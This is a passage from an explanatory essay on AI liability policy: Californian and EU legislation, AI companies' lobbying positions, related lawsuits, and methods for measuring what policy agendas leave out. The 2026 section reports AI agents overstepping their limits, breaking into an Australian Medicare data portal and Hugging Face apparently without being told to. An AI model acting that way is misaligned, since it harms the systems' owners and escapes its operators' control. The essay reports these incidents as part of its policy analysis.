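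Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's amendments. In a second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" and listed the link between liability and safety plans among the main benefits.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He didn't mention liability. Lawmakers had clearly raised liability, but the governor defeated it along with the rest of the bill, so the veto is poor evidence that anyone rejected liability in particular.

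### How transparency replaced liability in California

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on rules for advanced AI. The group published a draft report in March 2025, and staff of the Institute for Law & AI responded the next month with *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025). In the section on liability, they argued that liability suits a technology whose risks are uncertain and warned against "safe harbors", rules that protect a company from lawsuits if it meets certain conditions.

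The final report appeared in June without any serious discussion of liability, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Of these cases, this comes closest to a non-decision, because the group had the question in writing and did not pursue it. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. But the group may have concentrated on measures that Newsom seemed likely to accept. That would be an example of Friedrich's anticipated reactions, and it would not have required any company to lobby the group.

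Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on the group's advice. It required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. The Attorney General could seek penalties from companies that broke these rules, but *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, published by Wiener's office, says the bill "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". Late amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits and, according to an analysis by the California Assembly, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. The San Francisco Public Press's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* describes similar last-minute bargaining in New York, where legislators also gave up some of what their bill's sponsors had wanted.

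Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, and Newsom signed it later that month. Companies now have 15 days to report most serious incidents, the period Anthropic had asked for a year earlier. Wiener could have chosen that period for other reasons, but a researcher could trace the choice through drafts and emails.

SB 53 is the clearest example of replacement. California considered making companies pay for catastrophes, but instead required them to publish their plans for preventing them. These plans could still help plaintiffs because, as Transformer points out, judges and juries could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. However, the plans deal with catastrophic risks, so they would rarely help a patient who took the wrong dose of a painkiller.

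These two bills were about catastrophes from the beginning, so their omission of ordinary injuries from chatbots does not show that California ignored such injuries. Anyone who wanted to call the patient's problem a non-decision would have to check the state's other bills first.

### The European directive

The European Commission proposed its AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Unlike SB 1047, the directive would have helped individuals sue.

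Someone who sues a company for negligence normally has to prove fault, harm and a causal link between them. Proving the causal link is especially hard with AI because the victim can't examine the system that contains the evidence. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) explains that a court could have presumed this link once the victim had established fault and harm, leaving the company to disprove it. For systems that the law didn't class as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if proving the link was excessively difficult. Courts could also have ordered companies to hand over technical documents about high-risk systems if the claim was plausible.

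One gap in the directive was a recital, or explanatory note, that excluded harm resulting from a human decision when the AI system only gave information or a recommendation. The painkiller company might have argued that its chatbot only made a suggestion and that the patient decided to swallow the pills. According to Verfassungsblog, courts could have got round the exclusion where the system's advice had substantially shaped the decision.

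In July 2024 the Commission was still updating its draft AI Liability Directive to match the new AI Act. In November the technology lobby group DIGITALEUROPE called the directive "simply not needed" in its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (2024). In January 2025 a dozen trade associations asked the Commission to withdraw it. They included the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, the technology association CCIA Europe and MedTech Europe (2025), which represents makers of medical devices. On 11 February the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement".

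Axel Voss, the conservative German lawmaker in charge of the proposed AI liability directive in the European Parliament, had begun work on it that month. He called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025) and blamed industry lobbyists. "Instead of standing up to them, the Commission has caved," he said in IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI liability directive from consideration*.

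The dates fit Voss's explanation, but they also fit the Commission's. Several governments had doubts about the directive, and in May 2025 the Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary. US Vice President J.D. Vance had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris just before the announcement. A Verfassungsblog post suggests that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, though the directive was already in trouble.

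According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Commission formally withdrew the proposed directive in October 2025, before the legal affairs committee could hold the vote it had planned for January 2026. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, so members of parliament who want the directive back have to ask the Commission for a new one. Civil society groups had already asked for one in April, in an *Open Letter to the European Commission* (2025) that admitted the old draft could be improved.

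If DIGITALEUROPE was right, victims had lost very little. The EU had just revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. Under that directive, a victim has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. It covers personal injury, so the painkiller patient could use it, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses or violations of rights such as privacy. A job applicant rejected by biased software would probably have to rely on the negligence law of one of the 27 member states, without the help that the withdrawn directive would have given. The applicant looks like an example of a need for extra legislation, though DIGITALEUROPE said there were no such examples.

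### Google's request and the push for federal rules

In its March 2025 submission on the American AI Action Plan, Google asked that developers not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Platformer took this to mean that Google didn't want to be liable if someone used a future model to create a deadly pathogen. Google suggested that developers could instead give documentation, such as a description of how they trained the model, to the businesses that use their models, so that those businesses could comply with the law.

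This is an attempt at replacement, like the one that succeeded in California. Because the government had asked an open question, Google could try to settle the matter before anyone drafted a liability bill in response. The word "misuse" is also vague. It plainly covers a terrorist who asks for a pathogen, but a company might also apply it to a patient who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a painkiller even though its terms of service advise against it.

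Companies can also limit liability through *preemption*, in which a national law displaces state or local laws on the same subject. Most American law on compensation for injuries is state law. A federal AI law that displaced it broadly enough could end many lawsuits without mentioning liability, and a legislator might vote for it considering only its effect on paperwork. A narrower law could replace only AI-specific rules and leave injury claims alone. SB 1047 would have given way to any federal law that preempted it.

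In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed a European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI's *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation* calls consistent federal guidelines the best way to spur innovation and help start-ups. The publication Transformer described the request as a free pass to ignore California's regulations.

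| Company | On SB 1047 in 2024 | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, including shared liability for catastrophes, then cautiously favoured the bill | Endorsed SB 53; preferred federal rules but didn't want to wait for them |
| Google | Opposed it as bad for AI development in California | Asked that developers not be responsible for misuse by others |
| Meta | Opposed it, partly because developers might answer for other people's uses | Launched a super PAC in California to discourage AI regulation |
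| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules, without mentioning liability | Asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of its own rules |

None of the four companies asked for complete immunity in these documents. Google came closest to asking for a limit on liability, and only Anthropic asked for more liability, in cases of catastrophe. As a group, they wanted less state regulation than California was proposing, though they did not fully agree.

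The broadest attempt at preemption, a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, had failed by September 2025. At least initially, lawmakers considered this company-friendly limit and rejected it. Agenda research that counts only defeats for liability would miss this case.

### Lawsuits over harm

An injured person who can't persuade a legislature to act can still sue, and a court must address the claim, even if only to dismiss it. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of those who built, used or regulated an AI system. The cases come from a public database of AI incidents, earlier academic studies and the news. Some ended up in court, and others were protests, complaints or boycotts.

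The study sorts the resistance of companies and public bodies into six kinds. They denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted who could complain and where, defended the system as the right choice, kept information secret, or made small, slow concessions. Air Canada said that its chatbot, which had given a customer misleading information, was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that it was only a vendor and that employers made the hiring decisions. The court didn't accept that this exempted Workday from discrimination law.

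Some of these tactics can also keep a question from reaching a wider public. Idaho used a formula to set budgets for disabled people's care and said it was a trade secret, so the people whose budgets the state had cut couldn't check it. They argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to challenge the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement for the formula. Fourteen years after the dispute began, Idaho still hadn't fully put the replacement in place.

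The most relevant cases for chatbot users are the lawsuits over harm to teenagers against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech, not a product. If courts agreed, product liability law might not apply. Public-interest groups coordinated several of the lawsuits, which made individual tragedies look like a pattern. Character.AI introduced age checks while the cases were pending. The checks may protect other teenagers, but they don't settle what the company owes the families who sued.

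Pi and colleagues also describe a settlement in which Anthropic paid for its use of copyrighted material. They attribute the settlement to copyright law, which gave the claimants a clear right to enforce. Families who sue over a chatbot's conversation first have to establish how the law should classify that conversation. Existing law therefore affects which harms become legal claims, even when no company has acted to suppress the others.

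The study can't show how often any of the tactics succeeds because its sample isn't representative. The researchers looked for well-documented disputes and stopped adding cases when they no longer learned anything from new ones. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up before making a demand, which might include users whose terms of service require disputes to go to a distant court.

### What brought liability back in 2026

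In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that can carry out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November article in Information Age.

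The usual argument that users are responsible for misuse is hard to apply to the breach if nobody told the agent to break in. The victim was also a government, which can attract more attention than a patient with one chat transcript.

On 30 September, American senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

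The Medicare breach probably helped, but it was not the only cause. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and in September Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and AI leaders had called for a slowdown. The senators' focus on hacking suggests that the agents' break-ins mattered more to them than the lawsuits over teenagers.

Liability also came back in a narrower form. The Hawley–Murphy bill would help a company or government that an AI agent has hacked, but not the painkiller patient, because bad advice isn't hacking. The CLAIM Act may not have been meant for the patient either, since third parties are usually people other than a product's buyers and users.

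The Trump administration supported liability for a different reason. In September, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed an approval process that "supersedes product liability", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*. By October the White House preferred lawsuits to new safety rules. But *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubted that existing American law covers agents that act on their own.

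The White House offered liability as a substitute for regulation, whereas California legislators settled for transparency instead of liability. If the experts are right, the victims of a rogue agent could be left without a rule that prevents the harm or a lawsuit they can win. A researcher who counted the administration's statements as support for liability would need to check whether it also backed a bill to fill the gap.

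European lawmakers had a proposal ready because the Commission had withdrawn one a year before. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that Voss and other members of the European Parliament saw the agents' break-ins as evidence of gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, maintained that the AI Act was enough.

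*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission defended withdrawing the directive when lawmakers asked for it back. The parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen were divided. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Green member as saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." In Kingdon's model, this would be a policy window opening for an old solution, but the Commission still had to decide whether to propose anything.

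### Do companies want to escape ordinary law?

In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies combine warnings of catastrophe with requests for special treatment. She says they want a regulator that deals only with AI, preemption of state laws, and immunity from the antitrust laws that stop competitors from colluding. In her view, these measures would free the companies from ordinary law, including tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation.

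Teachout gives three reasons for this behaviour. Technology companies got used to special treatment under Section 230, a law that shielded internet platforms from many lawsuits for three decades. People who are good at forecasting AI risks often know little about law. Immunity could be worth trillions of dollars.

Teachout's alternative is to strengthen existing law and add safety rules. Investors avoid products likely to attract huge damages, so liability can stop a dangerous product before anyone builds it. Lawsuits made cars safer and forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still act if an industry captures the federal regulator.

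Anthropic's 2024 letters don't fit Teachout's argument well. The company warned of catastrophe, but it asked California to drop the proposed AI agency and described its version of SB 1047 as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law. By 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block risky training. That is closer to what Teachout describes, but supporting a new regulator isn't the same as asking to escape tort law.

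In its letter, OpenAI cited the danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a reason to keep California from regulating advanced models. It accepted that states could make rules about other matters, such as bias in hiring and deepfakes, and it did not ask for immunity from lawsuits.

Google's submission comes closest to fitting Teachout's claim about tort law, but Google barely mentioned safety in it, which suggests the company was hardly warning of catastrophe at the time. Meta objected to liability for other people's uses of its models and didn't warn of catastrophe either. So each part of the argument is true of some company, but none of these texts contains both a warning of catastrophe and a request to be free of tort law. Teachout's argument is stronger as a prediction about where a federal deal might lead than as a description of what the companies have asked for.

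A company's position on federal legislation is a fairly simple test of Teachout's claim. SB 1047 stated that its duties came on top of those in other laws and didn't limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. If the company's preferred federal bill contains a similar clause that also protects state injury claims, Teachout is wrong about that company. If its lobbyists ask Congress to remove the clause, Teachout is probably right.

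### The case for limiting liability

A company may have good reasons to oppose liability, and the most technical one concerns causation. Suppose that 10 in every million people who take a certain painkiller overdose by accident, compared with 14 in every million among those who ask a chatbot about the dose. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the chatbot causes about 4 of every 14 overdoses among its users, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 29%.

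If a court requires each patient to show that the chatbot probably caused the overdose, it will reject all 14 claims, and the company will pay nothing for the 4 injuries it caused. If the court instead presumes causation, and the company can't disprove it in individual cases, the company will pay for all 14, which is three and a half times the harm it caused. A presumption like the one in the European directive can therefore be unfair to a careful company, particularly for common injuries with many possible causes.

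The argument is weaker when a transcript exists. If the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and the patient took that dose an hour later, nobody needs statistics to link the two. The argument is also weaker when the company has evidence that the patient lacks, because the company could rebut the presumption by producing its logs.

AI companies also have less control over their products than car makers do. A developer can't foresee everything that millions of people will type, and some users work hard to get round its safeguards. Mozilla (2024), writing about SB 1047 with the AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, argued that responsibility should depend on each party's ability to cause or reduce harm. This sensible principle would often protect a developer from paying for what a determined criminal does, but it wouldn't excuse the painkiller company, which could test its chatbot's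 advice on doses far more easily than a patient could.

Developers of open models have the least control, because they can't monitor or correct a model after someone has downloaded it. They may also earn nothing from the people who use it, while their possible liability grows with every download. Their safest response is to stop giving models away. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that this would hurt start-ups, many of which can't afford to train their own. SB 1047's $100 million threshold didn't fully resolve this objection, because a start-up might be exempt from the bill and still lose the free model its business depends on.

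The strongest objection to liability is that it comes too late. Money can't compensate the dead, and a company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer is worth $10 billion, a disaster that costs $20 billion will bankrupt it, and so will one that costs $2 trillion. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives the company little extra reason to prevent the larger disaster. For risks on that scale, it makes more sense to require precautions than to rely on lawsuits afterward.

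Anthropic, by contrast, argued in 2024 that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a regulator might impose the wrong ones, whereas liability would leave companies free to find better ones. Weil and Arnold also think that liability works well under uncertainty and that insurance complements it.

The argument for acting before harm occurs is a good reason to add regulation, but it is a reason to limit liability only if companies can't afford both, or if legislators promise that companies that follow the rules can't be sued. Weil and Arnold call such promises a risky bet while people are unsure how large the risks are and what would reduce them. Under a broad enough promise, the painkiller company could defeat the patient's claim by proving it had followed every rule on biological weapons.

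## How to measure what an agenda leaves out

To show that the AI debate neglects an issue such as liability, a researcher has to compare the agenda with a *reference list* of issues compiled independently of it. Dividing an issue's share of the agenda by its share of the reference list gives its *coverage ratio*. A ratio below 1 means that the issue gets less attention than its share of the list would predict.

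### The procedure

1. Choose the agenda, such as every article about problems with AI in four newspapers over one year.
2. Build a reference list from court claims, incident reports, complaints or a public survey, covering the same country and period.
3. Write coding rules that define each issue and settle the borderline cases.
4. Code both sets by the same rules.
5. Calculate the ratio for every issue, including those nobody suspects of being neglected.
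6. Repeat the comparison with a different reference list.

The order matters because a researcher who already knows that liability gets little coverage can usually find some list on which it ranks higher. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar temptation in grading countries' AI policies. It requires evaluators to fix the set of documents and the search rules before scoring, so that nobody can add a helpful document after seeing a bad result.

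They also distinguish "absent" from "not scorable". An issue is absent if a proper search of the documents finds nothing about it. If the evaluator can't get or reliably translate the relevant documents, the issue is not scorable, and the evaluator leaves it out of the average. A study of omissions depends on this distinction. For example, Allaham and colleagues couldn't retrieve most of the news articles they had identified, and a researcher in that position can't assume that the missing articles didn't cover liability.

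### An invented example

Suppose a researcher collects 400 news articles about problems with AI, 300 court claims involving AI, and survey answers from 1,000 people, who each name the AI problem that matters most to them. The researcher labels each article, claim and answer with one main issue.

In this example, "liability" means whether an AI company must compensate someone its product has injured. The definition is narrow because almost any lawsuit for damages is about liability in the broad sense. Copyright has its own category. All the numbers in the table are invented.

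| Issue | Share of articles | Share of court claims | Ratio to court claims | Share of survey answers | Ratio to survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for injuries | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 8% | 0.63 |
| Copyright | 15% | 40% | 0.38 | 4% | 3.75 |
| Privacy | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 22% | 0.91 |
| Fraud | 15% | 8% | 1.88 | 25% | 0.60 |
| Unemployment | 30% | 2% | 15.00 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Other | 15% | 10% | 1.50 | 11% | 1.36 |

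Liability is 5% of the articles and 20% of the court claims, so its ratio is 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. Against the survey it is 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63. Both ratios are below 1, which is some evidence that the newspapers give liability too little coverage, but the size of the shortfall depends on the list. For copyright, one ratio is below 1 and the other is nearly 4, so whether the newspapers cover it too little or too much also depends on the list.

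The samples also add uncertainty, partly because the newspapers ran only 20 articles on liability. If all three sets are random samples, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.15 to 0.41 for the ratio of newspaper coverage to court claims, and about 0.39 to 1.01 for the ratio to the survey. The second interval includes 1, so the researcher couldn't rule out that newspapers cover liability about as much as the public's concern would predict.

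A ratio can also change when nothing has happened to the issue. If authors file 300 more copyright claims, liability drops from 20% of all claims to 10%, and its ratio doubles to 0.5, even though nobody has written anything more about injured users. Researchers should therefore publish the counts as well as the ratios.

### What each reference list overcounts

Court claims overcount harms that the law already recognises and that are worth a lawyer's time. Copyright owners, for example, have a clear right to enforce and often a lot of money at stake. Workers can rarely sue a company for replacing them with software, which is why unemployment has an absurd ratio of 15 in the example. Court claims also leave out people whose terms of service required private arbitration. If companies have kept some injuries out of court, a list of court claims will understate the gap the researcher is trying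 to measure.

Incident reports cover harms that never led to a lawsuit, but they favour sudden, visible events over slow ones. Some collections also rely on news reports, so using them to judge news coverage would be circular. An injury that no reporter covered would be missing from both sides of the ratio.

Complaints come from people who know that something went wrong and where to report it. The painkiller patient might complain, but a job applicant may never learn that software rejected the application. Organised groups can also dominate complaints and public comments. The IAPP found that copyright dominated individuals' comments on the American AI Action Plan, but that doesn't establish that it is the American public's main concern about AI.

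A public survey is the only one of these lists that can include people who haven't been harmed, but what it shows depends heavily on the question. Asking whether people are more concerned than excited about AI doesn't rank any issues, and neither does asking them to rate each risk separately. Answers to an open question can be too vague to show whether anyone has liability in mind. If the researcher supplies a list of answers instead, people can choose only from the issues the researcher thought of.

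Surveys are also a poor check on the news in particular. If McCombs is right that coverage affects which issues people consider important, readers of newspapers that ignore liability will rarely mention it. The ratio would then be close to 1 because the omission had made readers less likely to consider liability important.

All of these lists rest on the assumption that attention should be proportional to something. People who worry about catastrophic risk would reject a list of court claims, since nobody can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened. Liability might deserve little of legislators' time if existing law already compensates victims well, as DIGITALEUROPE argued it does in Europe. A low ratio is a reason to look into an issue, but it doesn't by itself show that the issue deserves more attention.

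### Coding for liability without relying on the word

A search for "liability" would miss a sentence saying that a manufacturer must compensate anyone its product hurts. It would also pick up every limited liability company. Coders can instead ask four questions about each text:

- Who is named as responsible?
- Who must pay?
- Who can enforce the duty?
- What remedy does the victim have?

The framework by Prabhakar and colleagues has indicators for most of this, each graded from 1 to 5. Three cover whether a policy allocates responsibility among developers, deployers and users, whether it sets out who is liable when AI causes harm, and whether victims can seek redress. A fourth covers enforcement and penalties. For redress, 1 means there are no mechanisms, 2 means they are limited or hard to use, 3 means some exist, 4 means they are clear and accessible, and 5 means they are comprehensive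 and include compensation.

Subtracting 1 from each grade gives a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means absent. The grades are in order but not evenly spaced, so a 4 isn't twice as good as a 2. The enforcement indicator measures only how well developed the penalties are, so coders should record separately whether a regulator, the victim or both can use them.

Suppose a company publishes this statement: "Accountability is at the heart of our work. We believe that AI should benefit everyone, and we welcome a continuing conversation about how to get this right." It scores zero on all four questions because it assigns no duties, requires nobody to pay, gives nobody the power to enforce anything and offers the painkiller patient nothing. A researcher who counted uses of the word "accountability" would still record the statement as coverage.

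A lenient coder might give the statement one point for responsibility, since the framework has a grade for "vaguely mentioned" responsibilities. The coding rules can prevent this by requiring a named party and a specific duty. The table applies the four questions to the invented statement and to some of the proposals from California, Brussels and Washington.

| Text | Who is responsible | Who must pay | Who can enforce | What the victim gets |
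|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statement | Nobody in particular | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of the most expensive models | Developers, through damages and penalties | The Attorney General | No new right to sue |
| SB 53 (law) | The largest developers | Developers, through penalties only | The Attorney General | No new right to sue |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Companies at fault | Companies at fault | Victims, in court | Compensation, with help in proving the cause |
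| Google's 2025 submission | Not developers, if others misuse a model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The answers are more useful separately than combined into one score. SB 53 does reasonably well on responsibility and enforcement, but it gives injured people no new legal claim, which a combined score could hide. Google's submission discusses liability in order to limit it, so coders need a fifth code to record whether a text would extend liability, restrict it or leave it unchanged.

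Prabhakar and colleagues haven't yet applied their framework to any country's full set of policies, so nobody knows how consistently evaluators would assign the grades. They also designed it for official policies. A company's letter can't create a right to compensation, so coders who adapt the framework to letters or news articles should grade what the text proposes or describes.

### Ethics documents by sector

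*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to measure omissions, compared organisations using 112 documents about AI ethics from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and intergovernmental bodies produced 54 of them, companies 26, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), including universities and professional associations, 32. Two people scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 if a topic was absent, 1 if it was minor and 2 if the document discussed it substantively.

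| | Public sector | NGOs | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of topics covered, out of 25 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average score across all topics, from 0 to 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

On average, companies covered 3.5 fewer topics than NGOs and 4.6 fewer than the public sector. They gave relatively high priority to bias and transparency, which seem to have technical fixes. NGOs emphasized accountability, misinformation and misuse more than companies did, and governments stressed unemployment and economic growth.

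Companies' lower average score comes almost entirely from the topics they skipped, rather than from superficial treatment of the topics they covered. When Schiff and colleagues left out absent topics, all three groups averaged between 1.5 and 1.63. Length probably explains part of the remaining difference. Schiff and colleagues didn't mark down short documents for brief discussion, but a 14-page document has less room for 25 topics than a 46-page one.

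More than half of the public-sector documents discussed in detail how at least one law applied to AI, compared with a third of those from NGOs and a fifth of those from companies. This measure is closer to liability, but a company could score well by explaining how it complies with privacy law, without mentioning who would pay an injured user.

Comparing sectors can reveal topics that NGOs include and companies omit. It works less well for topics that everybody omits, because there is no outside list to check the documents against. Schiff and colleagues developed their 25 topics partly by reading some of the documents, so a question that no organisation raised was unlikely to become a topic. They reduced this problem by recording additional topics as they went along. They also considered coding whether each organisation proposed a way to monitor its own conduct, but decided against it partly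 because such proposals were so rare. They rightly suggest that the absence may itself be a finding, and a researcher who drops every nearly empty category would miss findings of this kind.

The study offers several explanations for the differences, including that companies may use talk of social responsibility as a signal, but the documents can't show whether they do. Heymans and Heyman (2024), in *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, complain that there is no robust method for substantiating claims about the political motives behind AI guidelines using evidence beyond the guidelines themselves.

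### Newer comparisons with expert ratings

Two studies from 2026 do have an outside reference list, taken from a 2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratings with 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies, in technology and other industries. It counted a risk as acknowledged if a company recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if the company did nothing about it.

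Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk at all. Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, with 41 companies, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, with 35. None acknowledged that AI might concentrate power or that competition might lead developers to neglect safety, though experts ranked both among the five most severe risks. Across all 24 risks, there was no clear relationship between how severe a risk was and how often companies acknowledged it (correlation −0.16, confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

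Among the 13 companies in the top 100 that develop general-purpose AI, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk and only two acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. This fits poorly with the theory that the industry as a whole talks about catastrophe to avoid talking about present harms. But the sample excluded unlisted companies, including several developers of the most capable models, and a company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it. The study's funders included a bank, and some of the organisations that fund the researchers' institute were in the sample, though Saeri and colleagues say that none influenced the results.

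*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 American federal documents, both proposed and adopted, from January 2020 to January 2026. It counted how many documents mentioned each risk and how many of those described specific measures against it. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it described such measures. Experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, yet only 20% of the documents that covered fraud mentioned the financial sector.

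Hung and colleagues calculate a difference instead of a ratio. They convert the experts' ratings of each sector's vulnerability to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the sector's share of documents. A sector with the top rating and a 20% share gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. It would score zero only if every document about the risk mentioned it, so nearly every sector appears neglected. Hung and colleagues warn that a vulnerability rating and a share of documents aren't the same kind of quantity, and that readers should use the scores only to rank sectors. A coverage ratio avoids this problem only if both of its numbers are shares of comparable items.

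Neither study could have found that liability was missing, because the list of 24 risks has no category for compensation or redress. The painkiller case would probably fall under "overreliance and unsafe use", which 6 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged. Of the 684 federal documents, 82 mentioned that risk and 24 covered it in detail. These counts concern the danger to the patient and don't show whether anyone discussed who should pay.

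The federal archive also typically excludes general laws that weren't written with AI in mind, and most American injury law is both general and made by the states. A researcher who searched the archive for liability rules might find very little and conclude that victims have no protection, when they could already sue under ordinary negligence law.

### Agreement between coders

All of these numbers depend on people or software putting texts into the right categories. The usual check is to have two people code the same texts separately and see how often they agree. For a rare issue, simple agreement is misleading. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each finds five about liability, but only two of those articles are the same. They agree on those two and on the 92 that neither chose, so their agreement is 94%, even though they disagree about six of the eight articles that at least one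 of them chose.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. If each coder picked five articles at random, they would both choose a given article with probability 0.05 × 0.05 and both reject it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so they would agree 90.5% of the time. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so a perfect match scores 1. Here it is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

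Whether agreement between coders looks satisfactory can depend on the formula used to measure it. Zai and colleagues used a version of kappa that treats all categories as equally likely by chance. They reported scores of 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for speakers, and considered both satisfactory. With only two categories, that version would give the two coders described above a score of 0.88. A study of a neglected issue should therefore also report how often the coders agreed on the texts in which at least one of them found the issue.

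Coders should calculate agreement before they discuss their differences, as Prabhakar and colleagues recommend, because discussion can hide low initial agreement like that found in Birhane and colleagues' study of regulatory capture. Schiff and colleagues spent more than 40 hours reconciling their codes but give no agreement figure in the main article. Small disagreements can have large effects. In the invented example, a coder who counts ten more borderline articles as about liability raises liability's share from 5% to 7.5% and its ratio to court claims from 0.25 to 0.38.

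High agreement between coders also can't reveal a missing category. If the coding rules omit compensation, two careful coders can agree on every article and both overlook it. An easy precaution would be to ask a lawyer who represents injured people to read the rules before coding begins.

### How software can miss an absent issue

A *topic model* is a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together. The researcher then names each group, such as "copyright" or "export controls". This helps show what a large collection is about, but if no text discusses compensation, no group for it will appear, and the list can still look complete. One solution is to run the model on the news articles and the court claims together, so that the claims supply the missing topic, and then compare how common that topic is in each set.

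Rare issues can drop out even earlier. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) analysed 91 policies with several kinds of software. To find each policy area's distinctive vocabulary, it first removed every term that appeared in only one document. That is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it would also remove "compensation fund" if only one bill mentioned it.

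They also used software to turn passages and definitions of policy goals into numbers that represent their meaning, and then measured how similar the passages were to the definitions. Most scores fell between 40 and 65 out of 100. Policies chosen as models of safety and security averaged 53.3 on that goal and 54.7 on national security. Carvão and colleagues attribute this partly to real overlap between the goals and partly to the way such software compresses its scores. With so few low scores, it would be hard to tell whether a policy with 45 for compensation mentioned it briefly or not at all. Researchers could find out what score an absent subject gets by scoring texts that they know don't mention it. Even then, a high score would show only that a subject was present, not whether a provision created a duty or granted an exemption, so Google's request and the European directive could get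 similar scores.

Software that identifies people in the news has a similar weakness. In a study by Zai and colleagues, human coders attributed 3.2% of the frames to politicians, but software put politicians' share of the voices at 32.8%. The software detected names but couldn't reliably distinguish speakers from people who were merely mentioned. It put journalists' share at 14.6%, compared with 62.6% in the hand coding, because reporters seldom name themselves in their own articles. The same error could occur when an article quotes "a patient" without a name, which would be a particular problem for a study of liability because those patients are the most important people to count.

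Large language models are better suited to the four questions about liability because they can detect a duty to compensate however it is worded. But they, too, are normally used to search only for what the researcher asks about. Saeri and colleagues had a model check passages for the 24 risks, and people reviewed every classification. However, the model received only passages that contained certain keywords, so it may have missed risks described in other words.

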